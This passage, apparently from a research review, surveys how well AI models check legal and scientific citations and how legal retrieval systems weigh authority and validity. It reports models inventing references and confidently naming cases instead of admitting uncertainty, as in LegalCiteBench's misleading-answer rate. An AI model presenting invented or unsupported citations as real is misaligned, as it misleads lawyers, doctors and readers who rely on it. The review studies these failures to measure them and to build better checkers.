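Verma also ran a small exploratory test with closely related cases. He took a paragraph that correctly cited one case and replaced the citation with an earlier decision that the court in that case had distinguished or criticised. The substitute looks plausible because it comes from the same line of argument.

With the basic prompt, the models caught 71 to 100% of the substitutes that the first case had distinguished and 68 to 95% of those it had criticised. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 97% of the distinguished cases and 81% of the criticised ones. The models caught at most 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, so these substitutes seem easier to detect than wrong pages, although Verma suggests they may be harder. There were only 33 to 37 substitutes of each kind, so one answer changes a score by about three percentage points.

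Some models often raised false alarms. GPT-4o flagged about three-quarters of the good citations in this test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none. The test had at most 27 good citations of each kind, so these rates are rough too.

### Judgement and access

Comparing the two studies helps separate a model's judgement from its access to the text. Verma gave models the page, so a miss reflects poor judgement or a doubtful label. The Princeton agent had to find the page first, so a miss could also mean the page was unavailable or the agent had stopped looking.

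Liu, Stammbach and Henderson summarized the May results in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* and attributed GPT-5's 18% score on wrong pages to limited access rather than limited ability. Free databases often omit the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. But access explains only part of the problem. In the revised results, GPT-5 caught 53% of the wrong pages, and only about a fifth of the opinions the agents opened lacked usable text or page numbers. In Verma's tests, GPT-5 missed 23% of the wrong pages in briefs and 45% in court opinions even when it was given the page.

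Comparing GPT-5's 77% in Verma's briefs with the Princeton agent's 53% gives a rough idea of how much worse models do when they have to find the cited page themselves. But the two tests used different briefs, and Verma's model had only one citation to check at a time. A cleaner test would give the same model the same citations twice, once with the page supplied and once without.

Better access to case law would also help people. Someone without a lawyer often can't afford Westlaw or Lexis, so they may be unable to follow a warning to verify every citation. Canada has CanLII, a free database of judgments from all its courts, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But Liu and colleagues point out that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

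Neither study tested whether the cited case has authority. Verma acknowledges that his yes-or-no question doesn't cover whether a case is binding or still good law, and CourtListener doesn't record whether later courts have overruled a decision. A brief that accurately cited an overruled case such as *Roe v. Wade*, with the right page, could pass both tests.

### Five wrong pages in a hundred citations

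Both studies used far more bad citations than a careful brief would contain, which makes the flags look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. Suppose a lawyer checks a brief with 100 citations, of which five point to the wrong page. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 with reasoning had a recall of 59.8% on wrong pages in court opinions and a false positive rate of 13.1%:

wrong pages caught = 5 × 0.598 ≈ 3

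good citations flagged = 95 × 0.131 ≈ 12

The lawyer gets about 15 flags, of which only three are right, and two errors remain among the 85 citations without a flag. The same calculation with other results from Verma's study gives:

| Checker | Wrong pages caught, of 5 | Good citations flagged, of 95 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, basic prompt | 3.0 | 12.4 | 19% |
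| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict prompt | 3.7 | 18.5 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, basic prompt | 1.8 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 2.6 | 4.8 | 35% |

The flags are still useful because reading 15 pages takes much less time than reading 100, and a flagged citation is about eight times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But the lawyer can't treat the unflagged ones as verified. If checking a flag takes only a minute, GPT-5.4's extra false alarms may be worth accepting because it catches more bad citations. A court that punished filers based on these flags would usually be punishing people who had done nothing wrong.

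### Citations from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models can remember the right citations, which could help them avoid bad ones. It gave 21 models about 24,000 questions based on 1,000 American court opinions and did not let them search. In one task, the models read a lawyer's description of a client's problem and had to name the cases that the original opinion cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100.

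Poor memory only partly explains that score. One question, about a car search in New Jersey, had at least 13 correct citations, and the models could use only 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) per answer. They also earned no credit for relevant cases that the court hadn't cited. Two good lawyers researching the same problem would probably produce different lists, and each list would score poorly if graded against the other.

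The "misleading answer rate" in *LegalCiteBench* is the share of low-scoring answers (40 or less) that named a specific case rather than admitting uncertainty. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. But the prompt had told the models to list cases directly, and some of the cases they named may have been real and relevant.

Chen and colleagues then told three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3 14B, but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. Correct answers remained close to zero for all three, so the instruction made two of the models more cautious but did not improve their recall of the law.

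Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them. The scores for checking are higher, but much of the difference comes from the scoring and the questions. In one task, the model had to spot a wrong volume, page or series in a citation. It got full marks for accepting a correct citation and 20% of the marks for missing an error. If half the citations were correct, a program that always answered "no error" would score about 60. Of the 21 models, only SaulLM 54B, which was trained on legal text, did better, with 76.

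In another task, the model had to decide whether a case supported a legal principle, and scores ranged from 67 to 96. But a question could give away the answer. One described the Utah Supreme Court's decision in an estate dispute, then asked whether the lawyer could cite a Kansas hospital case for the same point. A model could reject the Kansas case just by noticing that the names didn't match.

### Overstated authority in Chinese research reports

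The tests above check one citation or a short excerpt. *LegalCiteTrust* has AI systems write full research reports on 72 questions of Chinese law, and then scores every citation to a law or case for existence, fidelity and applicability. A report loses marks for fidelity if it omits a condition, for instance, and for applicability if it uses a source for a stronger claim than the source supports. The trust score multiplies the three scores for each citation and averages the results:

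trust = average of (existence × fidelity × applicability)

Because the three scores are multiplied, a citation must do well on all of them. A source that exists and is accurately described still scores zero if it is irrelevant to the claim.

The most informative experiment gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, more and more ways to search:

| Search tools | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
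| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Laws | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Laws and cases | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Laws, cases and the web | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The model cited 146 cases across the reports when it could search for them, and four when it had no search tools. With search, the reports offered much more legal evidence, but the model described its sources less faithfully and applied them less well. These differences are small for 72 reports, and some may be due to chance, but they fit the pattern in commercial research tools, which sometimes misused real cases.

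The benchmark's final score adds a report's scores for coverage of the question and legal evidence, then multiplies the sum by its trust score. The version with law and case search had the highest final score of the four, although it had the lowest trust score. A lawyer who had to sign the report might prefer the version with fewer cases.

Trust scores can also be misleadingly high. A report that cites no laws or cases gets a perfect 1.0. Farui, a Chinese legal AI product, scored highest of the seven systems in the main comparison, at 0.91, but its reports cited very little and covered less than half of the required points.

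*LegalCiteTrust* also compared two ways of revising a finished report. Telling the model about problems with existence, fidelity and applicability raised trust more clearly than only removing sources that didn't exist. In the version with law and case search, citations lost an average of 0.09 points on existence, 0.08 on fidelity and 0.12 on applicability, so removing fake sources would not have fixed most of the problem.

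## Do models catch scientific citations that do not support the claim?

Models catch some scientific citations that don't support the claim, but they also reject many good ones, especially when they see only the abstract. Their accuracy depends heavily on whether they find the relevant sentences in the cited paper. The newest tests, from August and September 2026, used models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not the strongest models available in December.

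### How often researchers misreport their sources

Researchers were misreporting their sources long before chatbots existed. Studies call this a quotation error, even when the author quotes no words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations in the medical literature. They estimate that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way.

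About 8% of citations contained major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source. In one example, authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited papers that never mentioned the syndrome. About another 8% contained minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Raters agreed fairly well on what counted as an error, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that measured agreement. But error rates varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

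*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, put the total error rate at 25.4%. The later figure of 16.9% is lower because the counting method changed. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If a paper cites 100 references 156 times and gets 20 of those citations wrong, the error rate is 20% per reference but only 13% per citation. When Baethge and Jergas recounted the 28 older studies by citation, they got 17.0%. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

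Psychology has a similar problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite* mentions an estimate that one in ten citations in the field completely mischaracterises the cited findings.

### Typical errors

| Error | Finding in the source | Claim in the citing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation cited as a cause | Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes | Coffee prevents strokes |
| Animal result cited for humans | A drug shrank tumours in mice | The drug shrinks tumours |
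| Review cited for another paper's finding | A review mentions the result of someone else's trial | The review found this result |
| Dropped condition | Addiction was rare among hospital patients who received opioids | Addiction is rare among people who take opioids |

The last example is real. In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a short letter about addiction among hospital patients. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding before verifying* that later papers widely cited it as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction.

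Citing a review for another paper's finding is a different kind of error because the claim may be true. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, counts such citations separately from content errors. Baethge and Jergas estimate that they make up about 5% of medical citations. A program that only checks whether the source supports the claim would accept most of them, because the review contains the claim. It would also need to check whether the review cites another paper for the result.

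### References that do not exist

Some invented references now appear in published papers. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in papers accepted at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ACL. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), another project found the same invented reference in 16 papers.

Models without a search tool can invent many references. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models to answer 144 academic questions with references, under five sets of instructions. They looked up all 17,443 references in two databases. The highest share they could confirm was 47.5%, when Claude Sonnet wrote a survey of related work. When the instructions limited references to a particular span of years, usually recent ones, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share fell from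 38% to 12%. The true shares of real references are probably somewhat higher, because the lookup left many unresolved. Of 35 unresolved references they checked by hand, 16 were invented, four were real and the rest remained uncertain.

CiteAudit tests whether a checker can spot such references. It also counts a real paper with the wrong title, author or journal as fake. On references that Shi and colleagues had altered, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and flagged no genuine references. On references from real manuscripts, it caught 78% of the fakes but flagged 48% of the genuine references. The researchers' system, which searches the web and scholarly databases, caught 95% of the real-world fakes and flagged 5% of the genuine references. They argue that their altered references resemble natural errors because one commercial tool caught 72% of both. But that comparison leaves out false alarms,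 which rose sharply for both GPT-5.2 and the commercial tool on real manuscripts.

Despite its subtitle, *You Cited It, But Did You Read It?*, CiteAudit doesn't test whether a source supports the claim.

### Tests that use only the abstract

SciFact, a dataset from 2020, set the pattern for much of the later work. Experts wrote short scientific claims, and a program had to decide whether a paper's abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. The program also had to pick out the sentences that justified its answer.

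In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined SciFact with four other biomedical datasets into 14,274 pairs of claims and articles. The models received only titles and abstracts and chose among the same three labels. Large models from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5 averaged 72 to 74% accuracy. Med-V1, a 3-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for this task, reached 73%.

These scores are so close partly because the answer key is unreliable. Two reviewers examined 200 answers scored as Med-V1 errors. In about 70% of them, they decided that Med-V1's answer was also acceptable or that the claim was badly written. For example, one claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two. Med-V1 answered that the source partly supported the claim, but the label in the answer key was neutral.

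People also disagree on this task. Three annotators with biomedical training labelled 100 of the examples generated to train Med-V1. On the three broad labels, each annotator matched the group's eventual consensus 73 to 78% of the time.

Jin and colleagues then ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations from 6,152 clinical guidelines. It classified 54% of the claims as supported by the cited abstract and 5% as contradicted by it. Two reviewers checked 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32. One guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial found no lasting benefit. Most of the confirmed errors concerned how well a treatment works, so some could affect patients.

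Med-V1 found neither support nor contradiction for the remaining citations, about 41% of the total. When people read the sources, they find errors in only about 17% of medical citations. Many of the 41% are therefore probably good citations whose evidence is in the body of the paper rather than the abstract, although some must be Med-V1's mistakes. An abstract can be enough to show that a source contradicts a claim, but a lack of support in the abstract is weak evidence against a citation.

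### CiteGuard and the value of the full text

In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o human-written passages from computer science papers and the source each one cited, then asked whether the citation was right. GPT-4o accepted 17% of these correct citations when it saw the abstract and 36% when it saw the full text. Adding examples to the prompt changed little. Choi and colleagues attributed the rejections to GPT-4o's limited knowledge of the field, which made it sensitive to small differences in terminology.

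A newer model would probably accept more of these citations. But authors often cite a paper for a detail of its method or a minor result, and no model can find these in an abstract that omits them.

CiteGuard is an agent that reads a passage with its citation removed and searches for the missing paper. In its best-known result, using the DeepSeek-R1 model, it found the right paper for 68.1% of 130 computer science passages, and people found it for 69.2%. These scores measure skill at finding papers, so they do not show that CiteGuard judges support as well as people do. An agent can find the right paper by matching the topic, without checking the evidence. It can also lose credit for choosing a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

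The skill may not carry over to other fields either. With another model, Kimi K2, CiteGuard found 60% of the missing papers in computer science but 28% in biomedicine, where the test had only 20 passages.

### When the full paper narrows the abstract

A full paper can also weaken a claim that the abstract seems to support. Suppose an article about blood pressure cites a trial for this sentence:

> Walking programmes lower blood pressure in adults with hypertension.

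The trial's abstract contains almost the same claim:

> A 12-week walking programme lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg compared with usual care in adults with hypertension.

According to the methods section, the researchers enrolled only men over 60 who took no blood pressure medication. In the results section, the 8 mmHg figure comes from the 60 men who attended most of the sessions. Across all 100 men assigned to the programme, the difference was 4 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 9.

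That interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't rule out that the programme had no effect. The men who kept attending may also have been healthier than those who dropped out, which would make the programme look better than it was.

A checker that saw only the abstract would reasonably approve the citation, but one with the full paper should conclude that the claim goes too far. The trial supports a narrower claim, such as "In one trial, older men who kept up a walking programme had lower blood pressure than men who received usual care."

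A checker with the full paper might still miss the problem. If it searched for the sentence most similar to the claim, it would find the one in the abstract and might stop there.

### Finding the right sentences

In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) marked up citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers, including the passage that made each claim. He and colleagues note that programs did much better with claims and evidence that people had prepared than when they had to work from the original sentence and search the paper themselves.

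He and colleagues built a newer dataset of 1,444 citations from library and information science, with the full text of each cited paper. Three experts labelled each citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. In a minor error, the claim has some basis in the source but goes beyond it, as the walking claim does. In a major error, the source is unrelated, doesn't address the claim, contradicts it, or contains different figures or interpretations. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.75.

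The researchers then gave 18 models different kinds of evidence. The table shows the average macro-F1, out of 100, for the nine smaller models that they trained on the task:

| Evidence given to the model | Share of relevant sentences found | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | Not measured | 44 |
| Full text, keyword-based search using the original claim | 38% | 43 |
| Full text, GPT-5 mini search using the original claim | 50% | 44 |
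| Full text, GPT-5 mini search using a rewritten claim | 64% | 55 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 100% by definition | 55 |

Searching the full text with the original claim was no better than reading the abstract. Scores rose only when GPT-5 mini rewrote the claim before the search. It kept only the part the citation covered and phrased it as a statement about the cited study. Citing sentences often mix a source's finding with the author's own comments, and the comments can mislead a search.

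The other nine were general language models with no special training. The best, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, scored 69 with automatically retrieved evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47. GPT-5 mini scored 75 when people had prepared both the claim and the evidence, so better evidence would not remove all its errors.

The test set contained only 144 citations, so small differences between models mean little. He and colleagues also picked each model's best score from more combinations for the new method than for the old one, which slightly exaggerates the improvement. Still, all 18 models got their best automated result with evidence from the rewritten claims, which is hard to explain by chance.

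A checker's score on abstracts is a poor guide to how well it will do on full papers. The full text contains more support for good citations and more reasons to reject overstated ones, but these help only if the checker can find them. Nobody can calculate a full-text score from an abstract score, and the difference probably varies in size by field.

### Paywalls, tables and figures

A paywall often leaves a checker with only the abstract, or with nothing. Choi and colleagues found that search agents sometimes chose the wrong paper because they couldn't open a PDF and had to rely on titles and abstracts. In their test of deep-research agents, Onweller and colleagues counted both paywalled pages and pages that no longer existed as link failures, so a good citation to a subscription journal could fail. Recording "could not check" separately from "not supported" would be fairer.

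He and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from open-access articles, so their results don't show how a checker would perform on a typical reference list.

Tables cause a different difficulty because He and colleagues split each paper into sentences before searching it, and a number in a table means little without its row and column headings. In the walking trial, the result for all 100 men might appear only in a table, where a search of sentences could miss it.

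Figures are harder still, because a text-only program can process the caption but not the curve or image. Only one of the checking tools compared in *sciwrite-lint* covered figures. It checks whether a figure matches its caption and the surrounding text, which is a step short of checking whether a figure in one paper supports a claim in another.

### Medical answers with quotations

When models write the answers themselves, tests can also check whether a reader could verify each answer from what the model shows. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models received relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and had to follow each claim with an exact quotation.

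A program checked whether each quotation was exact. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether it supported every point in the claim, without seeing the rest of the guideline. For claims with only partial support, DeepSeek searched all the sections that the model had read for the missing evidence. These are the percentages of all claims for six of the models:

| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the further search |
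|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 78 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 76 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 74 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98 | 37 | 85 |
| Kimi K3 | 98 | 33 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 25 | 39 |

When Claude Opus 5's quotations failed to support a claim, they were usually too short, so its 37% doesn't mean that the guidelines failed to support the other 63% of its claims. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation mentioned the aspirin and its purpose but not the starting week.

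Across all 14 models, 87% of the shortfalls were added details like this. About 9% overstated the strength of a recommendation and 4% applied it to too many people. Only 12 of 3,145 presented an association as a cause. Causal errors are probably more common in other material, since guidelines consist largely of recommendations.

Claude scored low partly because its sentences are longer and contain more points to support. But it also scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the researchers explicitly asked for quotations that covered every point.

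Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims to check the judge, DeepSeek. Their kappa was 0.85 with each other and 0.81 to 0.86 with DeepSeek. Agreement between DeepSeek and another judge, Grok 4.3, was lower, at 0.65, so the exact percentages depend somewhat on the choice of judge. The final column uses a lenient standard, since the missing evidence could come from a section the answer hadn't cited.

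This was a fairly easy setting because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines. Models that cite from memory do much worse. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with references in the usual formats. When a reference led to a real article, Med-V1 classified its title and abstract as not supporting the claim in 43 to 56% of cases. The true rate may be lower because the full articles could contain support that the abstracts lack.

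Doctors may not catch these errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance (2026)* found that doctors were more likely to defer to an AI system if they thought its citation supported the answer, even when the answer was wrong. The system gave few wrong answers, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally, so the study can't show that the citations caused the doctors' trust.

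### Deep-research reports

Deep-research agents search the web many times and combine what they find into a long report with citations. Published scores for these citations differ widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system on DRACO reached 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but none of the models reached 78% in their fact check. The systems and scoring rules differed, so these figures don't show which agents are most reliable.

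More searching seemed to make the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its tools twice, 79% of its citations passed the fact check. The share fell to 46% with ten uses and to 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% with two uses to 58% with 150. At least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages throughout.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Their scoring may also contribute, because it can fail claims that are supported only by several sources combined, and agents that search more probably write more of these claims. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it.

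Other evidence suggests that combining sources is difficult. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examined three open-source systems in which several agents pass information to one another, and checked each agent's sentences against the information that agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. These agents ran on different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

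About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose in the main agent, which assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on notes that had no citation. Human annotators labelled 50 sentences to check the automated labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and the automated labels matched their final decisions 76% of the time.

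This method checks whether information is preserved as it passes between agents, but not whether the original web page was reliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. An agent could therefore do well on existing tests by accurately citing a poor study.

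## How can a research system check authority and support?

A research system can sort sources by authority before the model writes, then compare each claim with its source afterwards. An agent that accurately quotes an overruled case passes the second check but fails the first. Researchers have built and tested several parts of such a system, but their tests seldom show how much each part contributes.

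### The steps in order

Suppose a clerk to the federal judge in Chicago asks a research tool the question about disability and commuting. The tool first determines which court will decide and when the events happened. It searches for relevant documents, records the court, date and legal status of each, and then excludes or reorders the documents. A model drafts an answer from the remaining documents. Finally, the tool compares each claim with the page cited for it, and repairs, removes or flags the claims that fail.

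Fixed rules can do much of this, but every step also leaves something to a model or a person:

| Step | Fixed rules can | A model or person has to |
|---|---|---|
| Identify jurisdiction and date | Ask for the court and date if they are missing, and look up which courts bind that court | Recognise whether the question is one of federal or state law |
| Retrieve | Run keyword searches and follow citations | Choose search terms and spot relevant cases that use other words |
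| Attach metadata | Copy the court, date and publication status, and look up later treatment in a citator | Work out which part of a partly overruled case survives |
| Filter or rerank | Exclude provisions not in force on the date, and put binding sources first | Decide whether a binding case addresses the question |
| Draft | Require a pinpoint citation for each claim | Write the answer and separate holdings from dicta |
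| Verify | Confirm that the case exists and that quoted words are on the page | Decide whether the page supports the claim |
| Repair, remove or abstain | Apply a set action to each verdict | Narrow an overstated claim to fit its source |

An error in the first step spreads to all the others. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, note that people often leave out the year or place because they don't know the answer depends on it. If a tool then guesses the wrong court, it could rank every source by its authority in that court instead of the one that applies.

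### Why similarity search ignores rank and time

Many RAG systems search with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Information about a court's rank or a statute's repeal usually appears outside the passage, so it has little effect on the passage's numbers.

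In an analysis of legal RAG, de Martim describes three things that this kind of search loses, with examples from the Brazilian constitution.

A similarity search can miss the structure of a text. For example, part of Article 150 reads "religious entities and temples of any cult", but only the article's opening words and an intermediate item explain that governments may not tax them. The search can return that fragment without that context. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that the fragment depends on the opening words and not the reverse.

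Time is another. Article 6 lists social rights, and an amendment added housing in 2000. If someone asks whether the right existed in 1999, the old and new versions look almost identical to an embedding model. A fixed rule can choose between them by selecting the version for which

start of validity ≤ date in question < end of validity

The system has to store the date a law took effect separately from the date someone recorded it, because the two can differ.

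The third is the chain of official acts behind a rule, which de Martim calls its causal history. A complete archive of the text of Brazil's constitution would not show how courts have changed their reading of the presumption of innocence, because the wording has stayed the same since 1988. The courts allowed imprisonment after a second-level conviction in 1991, required a final judgment in 2009, reversed themselves in 2016, and returned to the 2009 position in 2019.

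De Martim therefore proposes that fixed procedures find the governing provisions, select the version and list the acts that produced it, while a language model interprets the question and writes the answer. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) likewise argues that legal search must treat validity and origin as constraints. Some changes still need judgement, such as when one law repeals another only by implication. De Martim recommends that the system flag this kind of conflict unless an official source has already recognised the repeal.

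De Martim did not test this design argument on any system. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) provides some evidence from 122 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court opinions in which the later opinion overruled the earlier one. Each question named the older case and asked whether it was still good law. A search counted as successful if the overruling opinion was among the first five results.

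| Search method | Found the overruling opinion |
|---|---|
| Small embedding model | 17% |
| Keyword search | 89% |
| Keyword search for the old case, then a lookup of what overruled it | 84% |
| Embedding search for the old case, then the same lookup | 93% |

Keyword search did well because an overruling opinion names the case it overrules. The embedding model ranked the old opinion above the overruling one. By default, it also processes only about the first 256 tokens of a text, so it may have missed the overruling passage.

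The two-step method is a simple form of tracing and the right idea, but this test was easy. The collection had only 244 opinions, and the second step could not fail because the lookup table already contained the correct pairs. In practice, a citator would have to supply that table. The method's lead over plain keyword search is also small enough to be due to chance.

Better embeddings may not solve the problem. Bacellar ran a similar test on 159 software security warnings, where the system had to find the later notice of a fix. None of the seven embedding models found it more than 28% of the time, even though the largest was about 15 times the size of the smallest. But all seven were small by current standards.

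### Legal-R1 adds a score for the court

One remedy is to add a court's rank to the similarity score. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, did this for Chinese criminal cases. In their system, one model plans the searches, a second selects and summarises sources, and a third writes the answer. Each candidate case *d* gets a base score:

Base(*d*) = α × Rel(*d*) + (1 − α) × Auth(*d*)

Rel is the case's relevance to the search and Auth is its court score: 1.1 for a high people's court, 1.05 for an intermediate court, and 1.0 for a primary or other local court. The weight α sets the balance between them. To avoid choosing several cases with the same outcome, the system then subtracts a penalty:

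*M*(*d*) = Base(*d*) − β × (greatest similarity in sentence to a case already chosen)

The effect of α is easiest to see with three invented cases, before any penalty:

| Case | Rel | Auth | Base, α = 0.9 | Base, α = 0.5 | Base, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high court | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | **0.980** |
| B, intermediate court | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.789 | 0.905 | 0.963 |
| C, primary court | 0.84 | 1.00 | **0.856** | **0.920** | 0.952 |

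Even with equal weights, the primary court's case (C) ranks first, because its lead over A in relevance (0.14) is larger than A's lead in court score (0.10). A overtakes C only when α falls below about 0.42.

The scale of the court scores matters as much as the weight. Pang and colleagues describe Auth as "normalized". If that means they rescale the three values to 0, 0.5 and 1, equal weights would give scores of 0.85 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.42 for C, which reverses the order.

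None of their tests isolates the court score. Switching from ordinary search to the full reranking raised Legal-R1's average on two Chinese legal benchmarks from 59.6 to 60.3, but lowered the average from 55.9 to 54.7 when an untrained model planned the searches. The reranking also includes the penalty for similar sentences and a model that sorts statutes, so the court score's contribution is unknown. It may be very small, because about 93% of the cases in the collection come from the lowest tier and share the same score. Yao and colleagues did isolate an authority filter, but it was for web pages and defined authority as the website's standing.

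In other systems, "authority" means popularity. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a program that predicts which cases a Canadian Federal Court decision cited. The program's authority features count how often other decisions cite each case. These counts make sense for predicting citations but, as with *Chevron*, not for judging authority.

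### A weighted score or a strict rule?

Pang and colleagues call their court score "a lightweight prior rather than a hard filter", so a very relevant case from a local court can still rank above a less relevant one from a higher court. That is reasonable in China, where ordinary judgments don't bind other courts, but it would be a mistake in the United States, where lower courts must follow precedents set by the courts above them.

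Suppose a tool used the same kind of formula there, with an authority score of 1 for binding cases and 0 for persuasive ones, and α = 0.8. A Seventh Circuit opinion on commuting has a relevance of 0.65 because it uses unusual vocabulary, and a Ninth Circuit opinion has 0.95:

Seventh Circuit: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.72

Ninth Circuit: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76

The persuasive opinion ranks above the one the judge must follow. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, any α below 0.5 prevents this, but it also puts a Seventh Circuit opinion about an unrelated tax dispute above the Ninth Circuit's opinion on commuting. No single weight avoids both errors. A better rule would first discard cases that don't address the question, then list binding cases before persuasive ones, using relevance only to order cases within each group.

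Legal-R1's court score is also limited for American law because it depends only on which court wrote the opinion. Seventh and Ninth Circuit opinions would receive the same score regardless of which judge was asking.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes both scoring and filtering documents. Its weighted score covers similarity, authority, jurisdiction, freshness, provenance and known conflicts. For legal tasks, the system may first have to exclude any document that doesn't apply in the jurisdiction, was not in force at the relevant time, is no longer valid, or comes from too weak a class of source. If no document passes, or if the highest authorities conflict, the system reports that it lacks a sufficient basis to answer.

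These filters suit statutes better than case law. Applied literally, they would exclude the Ninth Circuit's opinion from the Chicago judge's results, although the judge might want it if the Seventh Circuit had never ruled on the issue. They could also remove all of *Booth v. Maryland*, although part of it is still good law.

Strict rules can also fail when records are wrong. If a program extracts the wrong date from a regulation, a filter removes it entirely, whereas a score would only move it down the list. Wang and colleagues' system therefore excludes a document only when its confidence in the metadata is high. Otherwise, the metadata only affects the ranking. If too little evidence remains, the system relaxes its filters one at a time in a fixed order, and declines to answer if that fails.

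The researchers compared this system, their own commercial product, with Google's Gemini File Search running Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both answered 200 questions using about 73,000 Chinese administrative documents, many of them nearly identical. The system with filters scored 97.7 out of 100, and Google's scored 88.1. In one error, Google's service gave the allowance for certain doctoral graduates in a district of Shenzhen as 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

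The comparison doesn't show how much the filters helped, because the two systems also used different models, indexes and answer formats. Eight of the Google service's answers scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for up to 4 of the 9.6 points between the systems. Another seven cited an average of 13 sources and were still wrong. At least one of these looks like a misreading rather than a problem of version or place, because the service gave 80% for two budget weights that the rule set at 30% and 10%. A fair test of the filters would run the same system with and without them.

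### Checking claims against the page

A model that sorts sources by authority can still misdescribe the right one. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors in October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real source for a claim it did not support.

The Princeton checking agent had to find each cited opinion before it could read it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, studied the simpler situation in which the checker already has the document. Their system works in five stages:

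1. It separates the answer into claims and pairs each claim with its cited page.
2. It collects that page and up to two pages on either side.
3. It checks the claim against the cited page twice, once using text extracted by optical character recognition (OCR) and once using an image of the page. If the claim fails, it searches the neighbouring pages.
4. It combines the results. The image prevails in mild disagreements.
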